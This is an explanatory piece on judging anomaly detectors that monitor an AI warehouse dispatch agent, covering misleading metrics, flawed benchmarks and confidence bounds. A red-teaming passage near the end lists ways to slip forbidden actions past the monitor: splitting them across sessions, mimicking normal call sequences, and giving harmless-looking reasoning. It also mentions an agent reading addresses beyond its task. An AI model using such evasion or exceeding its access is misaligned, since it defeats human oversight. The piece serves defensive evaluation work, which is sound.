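### A high AUC with too many alarms

AUC summarises performance across all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, but for a warehouse that can tolerate a rate of only 0.3%, only the part of the ROC curve at or below that rate is relevant.

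Suppose the dispatch agent's detector has an AUC of 0.99, and the scores of normal and bad sessions follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector catches 83% of bad sessions, which gives about four real alarms and 100 false ones a day. Lowering the rate to 0.05% cuts the false alarms to five a day, but the detector then misses half of the bad sessions.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran six detectors on 250 real series, each with one anomaly that typically covered 0.34% of the time steps. The best AUC on each series had a median of 0.99, but the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which averages precision over all detection rates, had a median of only 0.51. A random detector's AUC-PR is roughly the share of anomalous steps, here close to zero, so 0.51 is far better than chance but still means a lot of false alarms.

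A detector with a high AUC can also miss whole events. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) gives an example of a detector that misses two anomalies but has an AUC of 0.97.

### One hit counted as a hundred

Many published results for time series use a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts every step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. The rule is used because a single alarm is enough to send someone to look, but it still counts a false alarm as only one step. If a detector flags one step of a 100-step anomaly and 10 scattered normal steps, its adjusted precision is 100/110, or 91%, although 10 of its 11 alarms were false.

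The rule rewards guessing. A detector that flags each step at random with probability *f* hits an anomaly of *L* steps at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*L*

For *f* = 1% and *L* = 1,000, this is over 99.99%. If 5% of all steps are anomalous, the adjusted precision is about 84%. F1, the usual summary, is

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

which comes to 0.91. Without the adjustment, the detection rate is 1%, the precision is 5% and F1 is 0.017.

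Kim and colleagues tested this on five widely used datasets. They compared random scores with seven published methods:

| Dataset | Best published method, adjusted F1 | Random scores, adjusted F1 | Random scores, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.935 | 0.969 | 0.216 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.855 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| Mars rover (MSL) | 0.927 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| Satellite (SMAP) | 0.942 | 0.961 | 0.227 |
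| Servers (SMD) | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.080 |

Random scores did best on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where anomalies last 90 steps on average, compared with hundreds or thousands in the others, so a random alarm is less likely to hit one.

Kim and colleagues also scored an untrained neural network without the adjustment. Its output is close to zero, so its anomaly score is simply the size of the sensor readings. On the water-treatment data, it had an F1 of 0.789, and only two of the seven trained methods did better. The feeding-robot detector by Park and colleagues scored 0.775 on the same data. Builders should therefore always compare a new detector with a trivial one. If the new detector doesn't score higher, either it or the test is too weak.

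Kim and colleagues suggest giving full credit for an anomaly only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of its steps. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a version that counts a detection only if it comes in the anomaly's first *k* steps. If a detector flags 1% of steps at random, it has about a 10% chance of catching a 100-step anomaly when *k* = 10, compared with 63% when a flag anywhere in the anomaly counts. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) uses a similar delay limit and also scores each anomaly as one event, however long it is. This combination best suits a monitor that must detect problems by a deadline.

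### Picking the best of many runs

Guessing is less likely to score well on newer measures, but Lyu found that some of them still fail when a researcher tries many versions and reports only the best. He generated up to 41 sets of uninformative scores for each series and checked how often the best set reached 90% of the best real detector's result.

| Measure | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
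| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close in time to an anomaly | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC, an AUC with tolerance for small timing errors | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, the same idea for precision and detection | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Lyu's work is a single-author preprint, and he chose the real detectors himself. The ordering held on most of the other datasets he tried, though on one the best of 41 reached the mark on 25% of series even with VUS-PR. Sellers and researchers rarely test random scores on purpose, but they try many settings and random starting points, and the same luck then raises a detector's score above what its skill alone would earn.

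Tolerance for timing errors can also raise a score by chance, since a wider margin around each anomaly is easier to hit. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) proposes to correct for this:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

In Lyu's tests, random scores typically had a VUS-ROC of 0.60, so a detector with 0.80 would have an adjusted score of (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.50.

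### Flaws in the benchmark data

Even a good measure can't rescue bad test data. Wu and Keogh examined popular collections from Yahoo, NASA, the company Numenta and a university laboratory, and found four flaws:

- Many anomalies were trivial. A single line of code, such as a limit on the jump between neighbouring readings, solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series.
- Anomalies were too common. In some NASA series, more than half of the test data was one continuous anomaly.
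- Labels were wrong. A series of New York taxi demand had five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that deserved a label just as much, among them Independence Day. A detector that found those would lose points for false alarms.
- Anomalies clustered near the end, because many machines run until they fail. A program that always flags the last reading would do well.

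Wu and Keogh concluded that researchers should abandon these collections. In their replacement, the archive that Lyu later used, each series has exactly one anomaly, and the detector has to locate it. This makes scoring simple, but it doesn't test whether the detector can tell if anything is wrong at all, which matters most in a warehouse. Wu and Keogh accept this and recommend measuring false alarms separately.

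Liu and Paparrizos object that real recordings usually contain several anomalies, and that labelling only the most obvious one creates new labelling errors. They also see no need to remove easy anomalies, because sophisticated detectors sometimes miss them. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, with labels that four people inspected with the help of detection algorithms. It uses separate series for tuning detectors and for scoring them, with VUS-PR as the main measure.

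The team tested 40 detectors. On single signals, simple statistical methods took more than half of the top 12 places. The best detector was a version of principal component analysis, a technique over a century old that describes data as a mixture of a few common patterns. Neural networks did better on recordings with many sensors, but principal component analysis still ranked near the top. Pretrained models were good at finding single odd values but weaker at finding long anomalies.

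Method developers have begun to adopt the benchmark. *PaAno* (2026), for example, uses it and drops point adjustment. According to *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), by September 2026 the best entries for single signals included several pretrained models that their developers had fine-tuned on the 48 series set aside for tuning. Other entries had less training data, so the ranking reflects differences in training data as well as in method. It is still unclear which methods perform best, according to *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, a 2026 conference paper.

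TSB-AD can help a warehouse choose candidate detectors, but it can't predict the alarm load, because it treats the choice of threshold as a separate problem and its measures either cover all thresholds or use the best one. Liu and Paparrizos may also have made the test easier through the way they selected some of the series. When they took single signals out of recordings with many sensors, they kept those on which at least one detector scored well. This removes bad labels, but it can also remove real faults that no detector finds.

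The anomalies are also far more common than in live operation. They make up about 5% of the time steps in the scoring sets, and the project page of *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) gives about 12% for the water-treatment data. The same page lists one recording from a pick-and-place machine, perhaps the machine most similar to the warehouse's robot arm. That recording contains three anomalies.

### What 60 caught faults prove

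Suppose the monitor catches all 60 injected faults. If its true miss rate is *m* and the faults are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. Setting that to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A monitor that misses one fault in 20 could still detect every fault in a test. When a monitor does detect every fault, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of faults tested, as long as that limit is small.

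| Faults caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 63% |
| 12 of 12 | 22% |
| 60 of 60 | 4.9% |
| 59 of 60 | 7.7% |
| 299 of 299 | 1.0% |

The second row matters if the 60 faults are made up of five kinds, with 12 of each. The miss rate for that mixture is probably below 5%, but the rate for worn bearings alone could be 22%.

Independent trials are hard to achieve. If the builder inserts the same bearing recording into 60 trips by the same robot, she has tested one bearing 60 times. Varying the robot, bearing, load and day brings the test closer to 60 independent trials. Realism also matters because the calculation applies only to faults like those in the test.

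The same approximation works for false alarms. If the fleet runs for one day (640 robot-hours) without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/640 per robot-hour, or about three a day across the fleet.

### Running silently beside live operation

Injected faults can't reproduce everything that happens on a working floor, so the complete monitor also needs a period of silent running, when it receives live data and records alarms but doesn't stop robots or notify supervisors. Existing protection, such as the scanner wired to the brakes, stays active. A reviewer checks the alarms each day and needs a way to step in if one reveals real danger.

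Running the monitor silently gives the first reliable count of false alarms in ordinary work. It also exposes missing data, slow networks and tasks that nobody thought to include in the baseline. Because the monitor doesn't intervene, the reviewer can see how each case ends, whereas if it stopped a robot, nobody could be sure that the robot would have hit anything.

The warehouse should decide beforehand what counts as passing, for example no more than 35 false alarms a day over four weeks that include a software update. Running the monitor silently doesn't test how supervisors will react to alarms, so the builder can later put a known, harmless test case in their queue and time the response.

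Misses are much harder to count in live data. A detector that catches 95% of bad sessions misses about one every four days, among nearly 40,000 sessions that raised no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 of those sessions has a 97.5% chance of containing no misses. Reviewers find more misses by reading sessions that scored just below the alarm threshold, sessions that led to customer complaints and sessions in which two logs disagree. These sessions aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the miss rate.

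After a change, the builder can rerun the stored faults within hours. The stored normal runs may no longer be valid, because a new language model can do the same job with different calls. She can get new normal runs by sending old orders through the new agent in its simulated warehouse. If she adjusts the detector whenever it misses a stored fault, the stored faults gradually become training data, and she has to add new faults.

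### Is catching everything that staff reported enough?

OpenAI said its internal monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, but a monitor can pass this test and still miss most bad sessions.

Four weeks of dispatch sessions contain about 140 bad ones. Suppose staff notice and report 20, mainly late totes and robots in the wrong place. If the monitor catches all 20 and none of the other 120, it passes this test even though it detected only 14% of the bad sessions. The unreported incidents are also likely to be of a different kind, such as an agent reading three addresses too many, which nobody on the floor would notice.

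A more demanding test is to have a few people who know how the monitor works spend time trying to get a forbidden action past it. They can split the action over several sessions, imitate a normal sequence of calls or give a harmless reason in the agent's written reasoning. Each successful attack shows the builder a specific gap, but the results still don't estimate the everyday miss rate, because the attacks aren't a random sample.

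### Questions to ask of a claim

In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues ask that a claim based on logs match its evidence, its standard of comparison and how it was checked. The questions below turn this into a checklist, using *TraceAegis* as the example. In that paper, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 for a medical triage agent and 0.96 for a purchasing agent.

| Question | Answer for *TraceAegis* |
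|---|---|
| Where did the bad cases come from? | The researchers created them, 300 for each agent |
| How common were they? | 300 of 1,600 traces, or 19%, about 375 times the warehouse's base rate |
| What counts as one detection? | One whole trace, which suits a supervisor who reviews sessions |
| What are the detection and false-alarm rates? | F1 mixes them, so the headline doesn't tell |
| Who chose the settings, and on which data? | There is no threshold to adjust, but the choice of language model changes the results a lot. Choosing it by its score on these traces would be tuning on test data |
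| How different are the test runs from each other? | They come from two fairly fixed workflows, so many may be close copies |
| How soon does the verdict come? | The detector judges a path of tool calls, so a buyer has to measure how many calls have run by then |
| Has it run on ordinary live work? | It has faced staged attacks at a company, without a count of false alarms in normal work |

The fourth answer matters most in practice. A detector that caught all 300 abnormal triage traces and raised 45 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.93, and so would one that caught 261 and raised none. If the test included all 1,300 normal traces, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.5%. The upper limit would be higher if some of those traces were used for the baseline instead. For the dispatch agent, a rate of 3.5% would mean about 350 false alarms a day.

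Running the monitor silently for a week, over 70,000 dispatch sessions, would narrow that range to a fraction of a percentage point. Only about 35 of those sessions would be bad, so most of the evidence on detection would still have to come from injected faults.
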